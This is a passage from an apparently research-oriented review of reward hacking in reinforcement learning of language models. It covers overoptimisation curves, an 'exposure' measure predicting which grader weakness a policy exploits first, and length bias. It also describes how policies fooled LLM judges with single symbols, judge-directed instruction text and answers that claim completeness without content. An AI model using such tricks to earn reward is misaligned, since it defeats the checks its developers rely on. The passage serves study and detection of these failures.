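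Real training also works from small samples. A group of 64 answers to the example problem would contain no correct answer 94 per cent of the time and at least one over-long answer 73 per cent of the time. Many updates would therefore reward over-long answers from groups that contain no correct one. Rad and colleagues compare this randomness to genetic drift. They also point out that selection cannot create a kind of answer whose starting probability is zero.

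GRPO may also favour common answers more strongly than the example does. In the model that Rad and colleagues analyse, the proportional growth rate of each kind of answer depends on its advantage multiplied by its current share. Over-long answers, at 2 per cent, would therefore get a further head start over correct ones, at 0.1 per cent. A very rare exploit might likewise spread slowly at first, even if it would dominate the eventual optimum. Adding a KL penalty brings their model's behaviour closer to the example's. Clipping, which limits how far one update can change an answer's probability, makes little difference in their model when the updates are small.

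The most serious omission may be the interaction between kinds of answer, which the example changes separately. A neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so rewarding one kind can make another more likely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this for a fixed grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. It finds that the share of accepted answers that are wrong can grow in two ways. Wrong answers that the grader accepts reinforce themselves, more strongly as they become more common. The change that moves the policy from rejected answers to correct ones may also move it past them to accepted errors. For example, if correct answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, the policy may learn to write longer answers and keep lengthening them until the grader cannot judge them. This second effect can instead suppress the errors.

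Moya and colleagues show that the true reward falls when the increase in the share of accepted answers that are wrong outweighs the rise in acceptance. Suppose the grader accepts 60 per cent of answers instead of 50, but 40 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong instead of 20. Accepted correct answers then fall from 40 to 36 per cent of the policy's output, although its proxy reward has risen.

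### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Most later work on the subject starts from the measurements that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) made in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold grader, to define the true reward. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold grader picked the better one in each pair. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these choices and used them as the training graders. They then optimised a policy against each training grader, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked its score from the gold grader.

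They set the starting policy's gold score to zero and defined d as the square root of the KL divergence. Two curves fitted the results well:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b describe the initial gain and the later decline, and they differ between methods and graders. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b, where the gold score is a²/4b. It returns to zero at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gold score is 1.25 at the peak and 1.16 at 60,000 samples. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Its formula cannot be right very close to the starting policy, because it gives an infinite slope there.

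Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples and then tested it with 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger graders gave higher gold scores. For best-of-N, both constants, *a* and *b*, changed smoothly with the logarithm of the grader's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* worked for every grader size, so a larger grader helped by reducing *b*, which makes the gold score peak later and higher. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion parameters, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores.

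More training data for the grader also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, graders of all sizes did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

Aouad and colleagues later proposed that the highest achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold grader and trained smaller graders on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest grader, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score and the plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so those results hardly distinguish the two. Under either formula, the returns from extra data diminish quickly. They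 tested their formula by selecting and reweighting answers from a fixed pool, without training a policy.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-N, because reinforcement learning reached the same gold score, and overoptimised, only at a much larger divergence. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, and its effect was much like that of stopping training early.

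The rise and fall also occurs beyond separate reward models. Wang and colleagues cite similar declines in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a rubric-trained run whose gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240, then fell as the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. But the pattern is not inevitable. Wahi summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on selection methods such as best-of-N, where the true reward may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover, depending on the grader's errors.

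### Noise or extrapolation?

The curves show the average gold score falling, but not which answers caused the fall. Simple noise in the proxy reward would not be enough to cause it. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy rewards then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The average true reward rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in the average proxy reward. That fraction is the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the variances of the true reward and the noise, so it is one half when the two variances are equal. The proxy reward exaggerates the improvement, but the average true reward never falls, however strong the selection.

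The gold scores did fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had some other distribution or another kind of error was involved. Possible causes include an extrapolation blind spot and unusually large random errors on a few answers, but a and b do not distinguish between them.

The experiment may also understate the problem, because the gold grader has the same architecture as the graders trained on its labels and may overrate some of the same answers. If both gave high marks to a 3,000-word solution with no substance, the experiment would count it as a success. Gao and colleagues therefore treat their measurements as a lower bound on overoptimisation.

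In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence of extrapolation. They collected the answers that a policy wrote during training and sorted them by whether they contained any token that the reward model's training data would not support at that point in the text. They then paired each answer with one from the initial policy and checked whether the reward model and a gold grader preferred the same one. The two agreed on 75.9 per cent of the pairs with supported answers, about the same as on the reward model's ordinary test set, but on only 58.1 per cent of those with unsupported answers. Unsupported answers also became more common as training went on.

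So the policy moved towards answers that its grader judged less reliably. Unfamiliarity may not be the only cause of the errors, because the unsupported pairs may also have been closer in quality and therefore harder to rank. Accuracy also does not show whether the reward model overrated or underrated the unfamiliar answers.

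## Which weakness does a policy exploit first, and can its onset be seen?

A grader can have many weaknesses that a policy never finds. Testing the grader on a list of bad answers shows which ones it accepts, but training can reinforce an answer only if the policy writes it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

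Here N is the number of answers the policy samples per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow a given pattern, and FPR is the grader's false-positive rate on that pattern. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded answers with that pattern per step at the start of training. If N is 256, a pattern that the policy writes 2.1 per cent of the time and the grader accepts 61 per cent of the time has an exposure of 3.3. A pattern that the grader accepts 90 per cent of the time has an exposure of only 1.4 if the policy writes it 0.6 per cent of the time.

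### Testing exposure with seeded patterns

Lyu and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. A language model judge compared the policy's final answer with a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. The researchers studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that judges sometimes accept, including stray punctuation, random characters, bare claims of correctness and text that imitates instructions to the judge.

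The original policy almost never wrote such answers. They made up 19 of 174,760 samples, so their exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted all of them. The researchers therefore seeded the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless ones. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples. The researchers trained three starting policies and rotated the doses, so that each pattern had a different dose in each policy. Because a judge's false-positive rates stayed the same while the doses changed, the researchers could separate the effects of the two.

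They measured both factors before training. They found p by sampling 4,000 answers from each starting policy on each set of problems, about 5 per cent of the number sampled in one training run. They found the false-positive rates by giving each judge every pattern as an answer to 471 problems.

The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, including three control runs without seeding. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that fit the pattern and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs, none of them controls. The first pattern that the policy exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest false-positive rate in six and the highest p in two. In five runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest p.

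The false-positive rate alone was a good guide to whether a policy would exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, it ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 97.4 per cent for exposure. Exposure helped most with patterns that the judge often accepted but the policy seldom wrote.

The 12 successes are not fully independent, because those runs began from only three fine-tuned policies. Worthless answers also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, a much higher share than in ordinary data. Six further runs addressed both problems. Each had its own starting policy, fine-tuned on data seeded with only two main patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples. The pattern with the higher p had the lower false-positive rate. The researchers recorded their predictions before training, and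 the pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. In four runs, the policy wrote that pattern 3.6 to 5.6 times as often as the other, which outweighed its lower false-positive rate. In the remaining two, the policy wrote it about a quarter less often than the other, but the judge accepted it three times as often.

They also recorded predictions for four runs in which a rule rejected one pattern, as if developers had patched that weakness. Predictions based on exposure were correct in three of the four runs, and those based on the false-positive rate were correct in none. When the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run, the policy exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the original.

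Exploitation began sooner in proportion to exposure. The formula Lyu and colleagues fitted to the main runs gives an onset of about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 68 for an exposure of 4. Its estimates were only rough. One prediction had a 90 per cent window from step 44 to step 153, and all six two-pattern runs reached exploitation before the centre of their windows.

In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 met the definition of exploitation. But the runs lasted only 300 steps, and the formula predicts that exploitation of a pattern with an exposure of 1 would start at about step 280. The cut-off is therefore partly due to the length of the runs, and a policy trained for longer might exploit rarer patterns.

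### Why a second weakness can take over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only which pattern comes first. Under GRPO, a pattern spreads only if its acceptance rate is above the group average. At the start of the two-pattern runs, the judges accepted about 21 per cent of answers, so a pattern accepted 60 per cent of the time had a clear advantage. Once that pattern fills most of each group, the average approaches 60 per cent and the advantage disappears. A pattern accepted 90 per cent of the time can then replace it, if the policy still writes answers with that pattern.

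In six of the runs, another pattern rose later, and each time it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. In four of the two-pattern runs, the pattern that rose first had the lower false-positive rate. The other pattern replaced it by step 300 in three of those four. In the fourth, the policy had stopped writing the other pattern, so the first one stayed in place. To predict where a long run will end, a developer therefore needs the false-positive rates of patterns that seem too rare to matter at the start.

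### The more accurate judge was easier to exploit

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a puzzling difference between two related judges in training without any seeding. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to check mathematical answers, which raised its recall from 49 to 62 per cent and its precision from 68 to 73 per cent on answers that a rule-based checker had not confirmed. They then used the original and fine-tuned models as judges for a 7-billion-parameter policy, each judging only the answers that the rules had rejected.

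With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward rose sharply after about 450 updates, while GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues used as a stand-in for the true reward, scored the policy lower and lower. The policy had begun to answer with single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text. With the original judge, the two rewards stayed close together, but that judge also accepted many worthless answers when the researchers tested it directly. They suggested that their policy was not strong enough to exploit those weaknesses.

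Lyu and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They trained the same three starting policies against both judges, so only the false-positive rates differed. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9 per cent, against 93.3 for the original), but on hard problems the policy exploited it in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the seeded patterns 63 and 61 per cent of the time, compared with 13 and 37 per cent for the original. The original judge's highest exposure passed 1.92 only in the run where the policy exploited it.

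Averages over similar answers can hide such differences. Huang and colleagues tested a range of symbol-only answers, and the fine-tuned judge accepted 30 per cent of them and the original judge 24 per cent. But for the single symbol that Lyu and colleagues seeded, the rates were 63 and 13 per cent. Lyu's team found that the rate for a particular wording could differ from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points, so an audit has to use the exact forms that the policy writes.

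High accuracy does not by itself make a judge exploitable. The small judge xVerify was 98.5 per cent accurate on ordinary answers and accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4 per cent of problems. No policy exploited it, and when Huang and colleagues trained against a larger version, that version's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. They argue that worthless text can steer a judge's written reasoning, and xVerify gives its verdict without any. The judges were also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate this cause.

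### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues used two sets of problems. The original policy succeeded in about 17 per cent of its attempts at the hard problems and 76 per cent of its attempts at the easy ones. They made 12 pairs of runs, and the two runs in each pair differed only in the problem set. The policy exploited the judge in seven of the runs on hard problems and in none of the runs on easy ones, where even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

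The judges were no more gullible on hard problems. In both sets, they accepted 14.7 per cent of the worthless answers early in training. The difference lies in how much GRPO credits each acceptance. If the judge gives 1 to accepted answers and 0 to the rest, and it accepts a share q of a group of eight, then each accepted answer has an advantage of

√( 7(1 − q) / 8q )

The factor 7/8 comes from estimating the standard deviation from a sample. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets 0.54. At first, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit got an advantage about 2.6 times as large on the hard set.

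Rejections also affect a pattern's advantage, which, averaged over acceptances and rejections, is roughly proportional to (FPR − q)/√(q(1 − q)). For a pattern that the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time, this is 0.96 when q is 21 per cent and −0.08 when q is 64 per cent, so the pattern would spread on hard problems and slowly die out on easy ones. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied this quantity by p, the result separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did, at 99.3 per cent, mainly because it did not overrate patterns on easy problems. The effect of difficulty remains somewhat uncertain because the hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, and the researchers did not train on sets from a single source.

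Other parts of the training set-up also affect when exploitation begins. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 runs in which models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters learned to write code. The policies could earn full reward by replacing the tests or by tailoring code to the few visible examples. A program gave the reward, so these runs show how exploits spread but not how learned graders fail. The paper defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited the tests. Some policies reached onset later than others even though they had exploited the tests more often before training. Sampling more answers per problem led to an earlier onset, which fits the N in the exposure formula. Putting easy problems first also led to an earlier onset than many other orders, possibly because the hard problems then came together at the end, with few correct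 answers to compete with the exploit.

Onset varied a lot even between runs with identical settings. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to estimate the median onset of five more, the error averaged 23.5 per cent. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, predicted the median onset for the larger model with an error of 11.3 per cent. They then used the simulator to choose four problem orders, which on average delayed onset by 96.6 per cent compared with four ordinary orders.

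### CHERRL, an environment with a known flaw

Near-empty answers are easy to recognise once someone looks for them. A judge that marks essays or medical advice against a rubric may have subtler weaknesses, several at a time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, an environment in which the researchers choose the flaw. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, which gives the clean score. A second judge checks for one chosen feature and sets b to 1 if it is present and 0 if not. Training maximises

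proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

This makes the flaw a fixed preference, because the bonus applies from the first update and to answers of every length. The clean score is a proxy for the true reward. On sampled answers, it differed from the researchers' own marks by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues trained a policy with 4 billion parameters, using a model with 27 billion as both judges. They tested bonuses for four features (particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed three-part structure) on two datasets, one of instruction-following tasks and one of medical questions. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, and the harm varied. Training on medical questions raised its benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus and to 44.4 with the bonus for particular words, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise.

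Wang and colleagues dated the onset by requiring two measures to reach their thresholds at once: the average gap between proxy reward and clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15 to 30 per cent, and took the step that came up most often. The table gives that step, with the earliest and latest steps in brackets. The last column gives the estimate of a detection agent that did not have the clean score.

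| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset step | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| Instructions | Three-part structure | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
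| Medical | Warm closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |

The odds ratio measures whether a feature tended to occur in good answers during the first 60 steps. It is the odds that an answer with a clean score above 0.5 contains the feature, divided by the same odds for other answers. Within each dataset, features with higher ratios came into use earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for good answers also reinforces whatever tends to accompany them. But none of the ratios is far above 1, so the evidence is mainly that features less common in good answers took longer to spread.

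The pattern is also less stable than Wang and colleagues claim. They repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and concluded that the relation held. But with both bonuses, the three-part structure had a higher odds ratio than the particular words in medical answers, yet its onset came much later (step 316 against 133, and step 262 against 70). The odds ratio also leaves out how often the policy writes a feature, which is half of what exposure measures.

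One of the two runs without exploitation rewarded warm closing phrases in instruction-following tasks, and the other rewarded the three-part structure in medical answers. In both, the proxy reward and the clean score stayed close. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy wrote such answers too rarely to discover the bonus in the time available, but they did not test this with longer training.

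The three-part structure also spread unusually slowly after its onset. Its share of answers took about 140 steps to grow from 20 to 30 per cent, whatever the size of the bonus. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the structure correctly in 66 per cent of attempts and the other features in at least 95 per cent. A grader's bias toward an elaborate structure may therefore do harm only gradually while the policy is still learning to write it.

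### Finding the onset in a training log

Developers of a real system have no clean score to compare with the proxy reward. Wang and colleagues therefore built a language-model agent that reads only the step numbers, prompts, rubrics, answers and proxy rewards that an ordinary training log would contain. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses what shortcut the policy has learned, writes code to count it, and examines the steps around the point where the count rises.

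The best version's estimate of the onset was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of the error came from the three-part structure, where the change was gradual and the estimate still fell within the range of plausible onsets. General coding agents given the same logs were off by an average of 33 to 70 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps without comparing the steps, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Stylistic exploits can look harmless in any single answer, so comparing answers over time seems to have made them visible.

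The agent examined finished runs, so it could read late answers in which the shortcut was already common. It dated the onset afterwards and gave no live warning. Wang and colleagues scored it only on the six runs with exploitation, so its false alarm rate is unknown. It also had tools for detecting familiar kinds of shortcut. Its diagnosis could be wrong even when its estimate of the onset was close. In the run that rewarded warm closing phrases, it identified the shortcut as padding with commentary.

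Questioning the policy during training might give an earlier warning. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained policies to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. At intervals, they showed the policy a fixed set of programs and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how someone might exploit the difference. Other language models scored how well the policy understood each point. These scores rose before exploitation became frequent, and high scores predicted later exploitation even while exploitation was still rare. But they did not test learned graders, and a policy may find it harder to describe a learned grader's bias toward certain wording than a gap in a set of tests.

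### Applying exposure to over-long answers

None of these experiments shows when a policy would start using over-long reasoning to exploit a grader. A long argument could not have misled the judges in the study by Lyu and colleagues, because they saw only the policy's final boxed answer or, if there was none, the last 1,000 characters. CHERRL rewarded features of style and layout. The closest case is in the study by Huang and colleagues, where the policy wrote meaningless text that was sometimes long but never resembled reasoning.

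The exposure formula applies to any kind of answer. In the earlier example of a hard problem, 2 per cent of the answers were wrong and over-long, and the grader accepted 60 per cent of those. With 256 samples per step, their exposure would be 3.1, against 0.24 for correct answers. The false-positive rate is harder to measure for these answers than for a stray symbol. Researchers can submit the same symbol as the answer to 471 problems, but they need a different long, wrong solution for each problem, and someone has to confirm that it is wrong.

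A policy also needs many samples to learn to exploit a rare kind of answer. Lyu and colleagues calculate that a pattern missing from all 4,000 samples could make up as much as 0.075 per cent of the policy's answers, an exposure of 0.19. That was too little to matter in 300 steps with a policy of 1.5 billion parameters. A run with 4,096 samples per step would raise that exposure to about 3.

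## When is growing length or unusual structure a sign of exploitation?

Answers often get longer during training, but length alone does not show that a policy is exploiting its grader. A longer answer may include a derivation that the shorter one skipped. It may instead contain padding that raises the grader's score at any length, or be too long for the grader to judge. Answers can also grow for reasons unrelated to the grader.

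### Growth without a flaw in the grader

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, says that responses quickly grew longer when a generative judge supplied the reward. Most of the growth was in the reasoning, but the judge received only the final answer. The report therefore does not count this growth as reward hacking. The judge could not have rewarded longer reasoning directly, although longer reasoning may have led to final answers that it scored higher.

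Length also grows when the reward is a plain check of correctness. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) tracked a fixed set of questions that the policy had learned to answer correctly every time. Accuracy on them levelled off, but its answers kept getting longer.

*RL in Name Only* (2025) attributes growing answer length to the training objective. As a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, its wrong answers became longer while its correct ones stayed about the same length. The objective divides each answer's advantage evenly among its tokens. An advantage of −1 becomes −0.01 per token in a 100-token answer but −0.001 per token in a 1,000-token answer, so training discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one.

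Developers can test whether the reward is causing changes in length by changing the reward and comparing the runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) made this comparison with an audio reasoning model. Under plain GRPO, with a reward for the outcome alone, the answers shrank almost to nothing. With a rubric-based reward and no length penalty, they grew until their length became unstable, without a matching gain in correctness. The reward affected length, but the comparison does not show whether the grader gave longer answers higher scores at every length or misjudged only the very long ones.

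### Four tests

Four tests help to separate the remaining explanations. The table gives the result to expect if only one explanation were true.

| Test | Longer answers are better | Fixed preference for length | Extrapolation blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate by length | Steady | Rises within the tested range | Steady within the range, then rises |
| Padding added to a wrong answer | Score does not rise | Score rises at any length | Score rises only beyond the range |
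| Gain in proxy reward at matched length | Can be small | Small | Small |
| Independent score during training | Rises | May rise, stall or fall | Stalls or falls |

Developers measure how the false-positive rate varies with length by grading wrong answers both within and beyond the range of lengths in the grader's training data. But as in DeltaBench, longer answers may belong to harder problems.

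Not every grader fails on answers outside the range of lengths it was trained on. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) sorted training answers into four groups by length, trained graders on each group, and tested them all on long-form answers. Graders that output a score directly did about equally well whichever group they were trained on. Generative graders tended to be more accurate after training on longer text. But these tests used a fixed set of answers, not the output of a policy trained against the graders.

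To test the effect of length separately from difficulty, one can pad a wrong solution with text that neither fixes the error nor adds a new one, then grade it again. For the hypothetical graders tested on answers of up to 800 words, padding a wrong solution from 300 to 700 words would be enough to reveal the fixed preference for length, but revealing the blind spot would require padding well beyond 800 words.

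The matched-length test compares answers of the same length from before and after training. Suppose that before training, 80 per cent of answers are short and score 0, and 20 per cent are long and score 1. After training, 20 per cent are short, 80 per cent are long, and both kinds score 0.1 more. The average proxy reward has risen by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9, but only 0.1 of that increase, or 14 per cent, remains at matched length. The other 86 per cent came from writing more long answers. The test does not show whether the extra length was useful.

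If an independent score falls while the proxy reward rises, the policy is overoptimised, but the fall does not show what is wrong with the training grader. The independent grader must also not share the training grader's bias toward length. The fall may also come simply from answers being cut off. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) added direct rewards for length to training on mathematics, and accuracy fell as more answers reached the maximum length before they were finished.

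### How much of the reward gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied the matched-length test to reward models for long-form questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and dialogue (RLCD). They trained 7-billion-parameter policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO. They grouped the answers by length into 20-token bands and compared the rewards within each band.

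A second kind of training replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. A panel of prompted language models compared the answers from both kinds of training with those of the starting policy. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

| Data | Length before | Length after PPO | Share of reward gain left at matched length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length-only reward |
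|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all the gain in proxy reward came from writing longer answers. This estimate is rough because few answers from before and after training had the same length. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15.1 per cent of the gain did not come from length. On Stack, the starting answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had less room to raise its reward by writing more.

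The panel in the length-only experiments responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting policy averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 per cent of comparisons, while answers from the policy trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent. Training for length had evidently changed other qualities too. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive text and so pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers.

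The reward models exaggerated a mild preference for longer answers in their training data. The longer answer was preferred in 56 to 63 per cent of the labelled pairs, but among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

This is strong evidence of a fixed preference, but it does not show whether the reward models also had blind spots. The trained policy's dialogue answers averaged 94 tokens, about twice the 45-token average in the preference data, but Singhal and colleagues did not measure whether the reward models became less accurate at such lengths.

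Later graders have continued to prefer longer answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compared several methods for removing this preference, and the best still left a correlation of 0.468 between score and length on a fixed benchmark. Dai and colleagues describe a run in which PPO pushed answers close to the maximum length the model could generate. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that plain GRPO doubled the average answer length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Much of the extra text was unnecessary, because another method in the paper achieved similar or larger gains at almost the original length.

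*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a large reasoning model, deals more directly with untested answers. Its developers trained their generative judges on answers of many lengths and added adversarial examples. Tests before policy training still often failed to prevent length bias during it, so the developers monitored the policy for this bias throughout. The tests may have failed because the judges had a blind spot, or because they had a fixed length preference that was too small to stand out in a test and was then amplified by optimisation.

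### Longer answers that are mostly better

In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the same optimiser each time and varied only the prompts and the reward. The reward came from either a check of the final answer or a reward model that scored the whole response.

On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the policies trained with answer checks wrote a median of 434 to 440 tokens. With the reward model, the median was 400 tokens after training on mathematics problems, 528 after training on questions from many subjects, and 729 after training on chat prompts. A uniform preference for length cannot explain this pattern, because training on mathematics problems led to shorter answers with the reward model than with the answer check. The chat-trained policy also did not write longer answers on every task, since all the trained policies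 stayed between 433 and 557 tokens on mathematics problems, close to the original model's 466.

The chat-trained policy had a win rate of 79.4 per cent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 64.2 per cent for the policy trained on mathematics with answer checks. Yin and colleagues then applied style control, which uses regression to remove the estimated effects of length and formatting. This adjustment lowered the win rates of the policies trained on chat prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points but did not change the order of the policies. The gap between the chat-trained and mathematics-trained policies narrowed only from 15.2 to 14.2 points.

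Length had a larger effect on AlpacaEval, where correcting for it is worthwhile. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites earlier work in which the correction raised the benchmark's agreement with Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction lowered the chat-trained policy's win rate from 68.8 to 61.2 per cent and the mathematics-trained policy's from 30.8 to 29.9. Its effect varied during training. Between the fifth and tenth passes through the chat prompts, the uncorrected win rate rose by 11.9 points and the corrected rate by only 2.7. Over the next five passes, the uncorrected rate rose by 10.4 points and the corrected rate by 16.1. A single measurement at the tenth pass would have made the improvement look much more like padding.

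The choice of judge mattered more than the correction for length. When Yin and colleagues replaced their judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained policy's lead over the mathematics-trained policy on AlpacaEval shrank from 31.3 to 13.0 points.

The policy's accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 71.6 to 79.2 per cent, almost as high as with direct training on mathematics, so there is no sign of overoptimisation. The evidence suggests that the answers improved, with some benefit from length. It does not rule out blind spots in the reward model, because Yin and colleagues did not test the reward model's accuracy at different lengths. Style control removes only the average effect of length, so it would miss an occasional long, wrong answer that both the reward model and the judge accept.

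### Answers that certify themselves

Unusual structure can be easier to diagnose than length, because a reader can check whether the promised content is there. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer science questions, with a 32-billion-parameter model grading the answers against a rubric. In one method, the policy first imitated answers by a larger model that had been given the rubric and told to maximise its score. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the policy increasingly claimed to have met the criteria without supplying the content.

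One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The policy's response described the derivation as complete and "at least 7000 words long". A derivation of that length would not have fitted in the judge's 8,192-token context, but the judge gave the response full marks. A response from a policy trained by another method supplied actual formulas and scored 0.648.

After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses. The same judge then regraded the flagged responses, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text. The mean score over all 4,096 responses fell from 0.830 to 0.422. Removing credit for quotations that were missing from the response or contained only a heading lowered the mean further, to 0.404. The unflagged responses kept their scores, so the regrading alone lowered the flagged ones by an average of 0.54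 points.

Some of that loss may reflect stricter grading in general. With the other method, which trained the policy on its own responses before reinforcement learning, the mean fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. But the search had flagged 1.7 per cent of those responses, so this comparison barely tests how the new instructions affect sound answers. On held-out questions, GPT-4o-mini graded every response under similar instructions. It gave 0.815 to a 7-billion-parameter model trained with imitation and reinforcement learning, and 0.682 to one trained with imitation alone. The severity of the problem therefore depends on the judge, the checkpoint or both.

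In a separate run, where the larger model had received the rubric but no instruction to maximise its score, the policy learned a different empty structure. It wrote outlines of what the reader should discuss or provide, and the judge gave one of them 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6 per cent of responses as outlines, although it could also flag legitimate advice. Regrading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

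Policies have also earned reward for near-empty answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which responses collapsed to fewer than 30 tokens.

The results of Wang and colleagues show exploitation, but not a failure caused by length. The same judge withdrew much of the credit when its instructions changed, so it could often detect missing content. Under the original instructions, it had accepted a claim of completeness in place of the content. Ordinary test answers would contain few such claims, so in that sense the judge had a structural blind spot, although Wang and colleagues did not measure how its false-positive rate differed between familiar and unfamiliar structures.

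### A grader that preferred the policy to the experts

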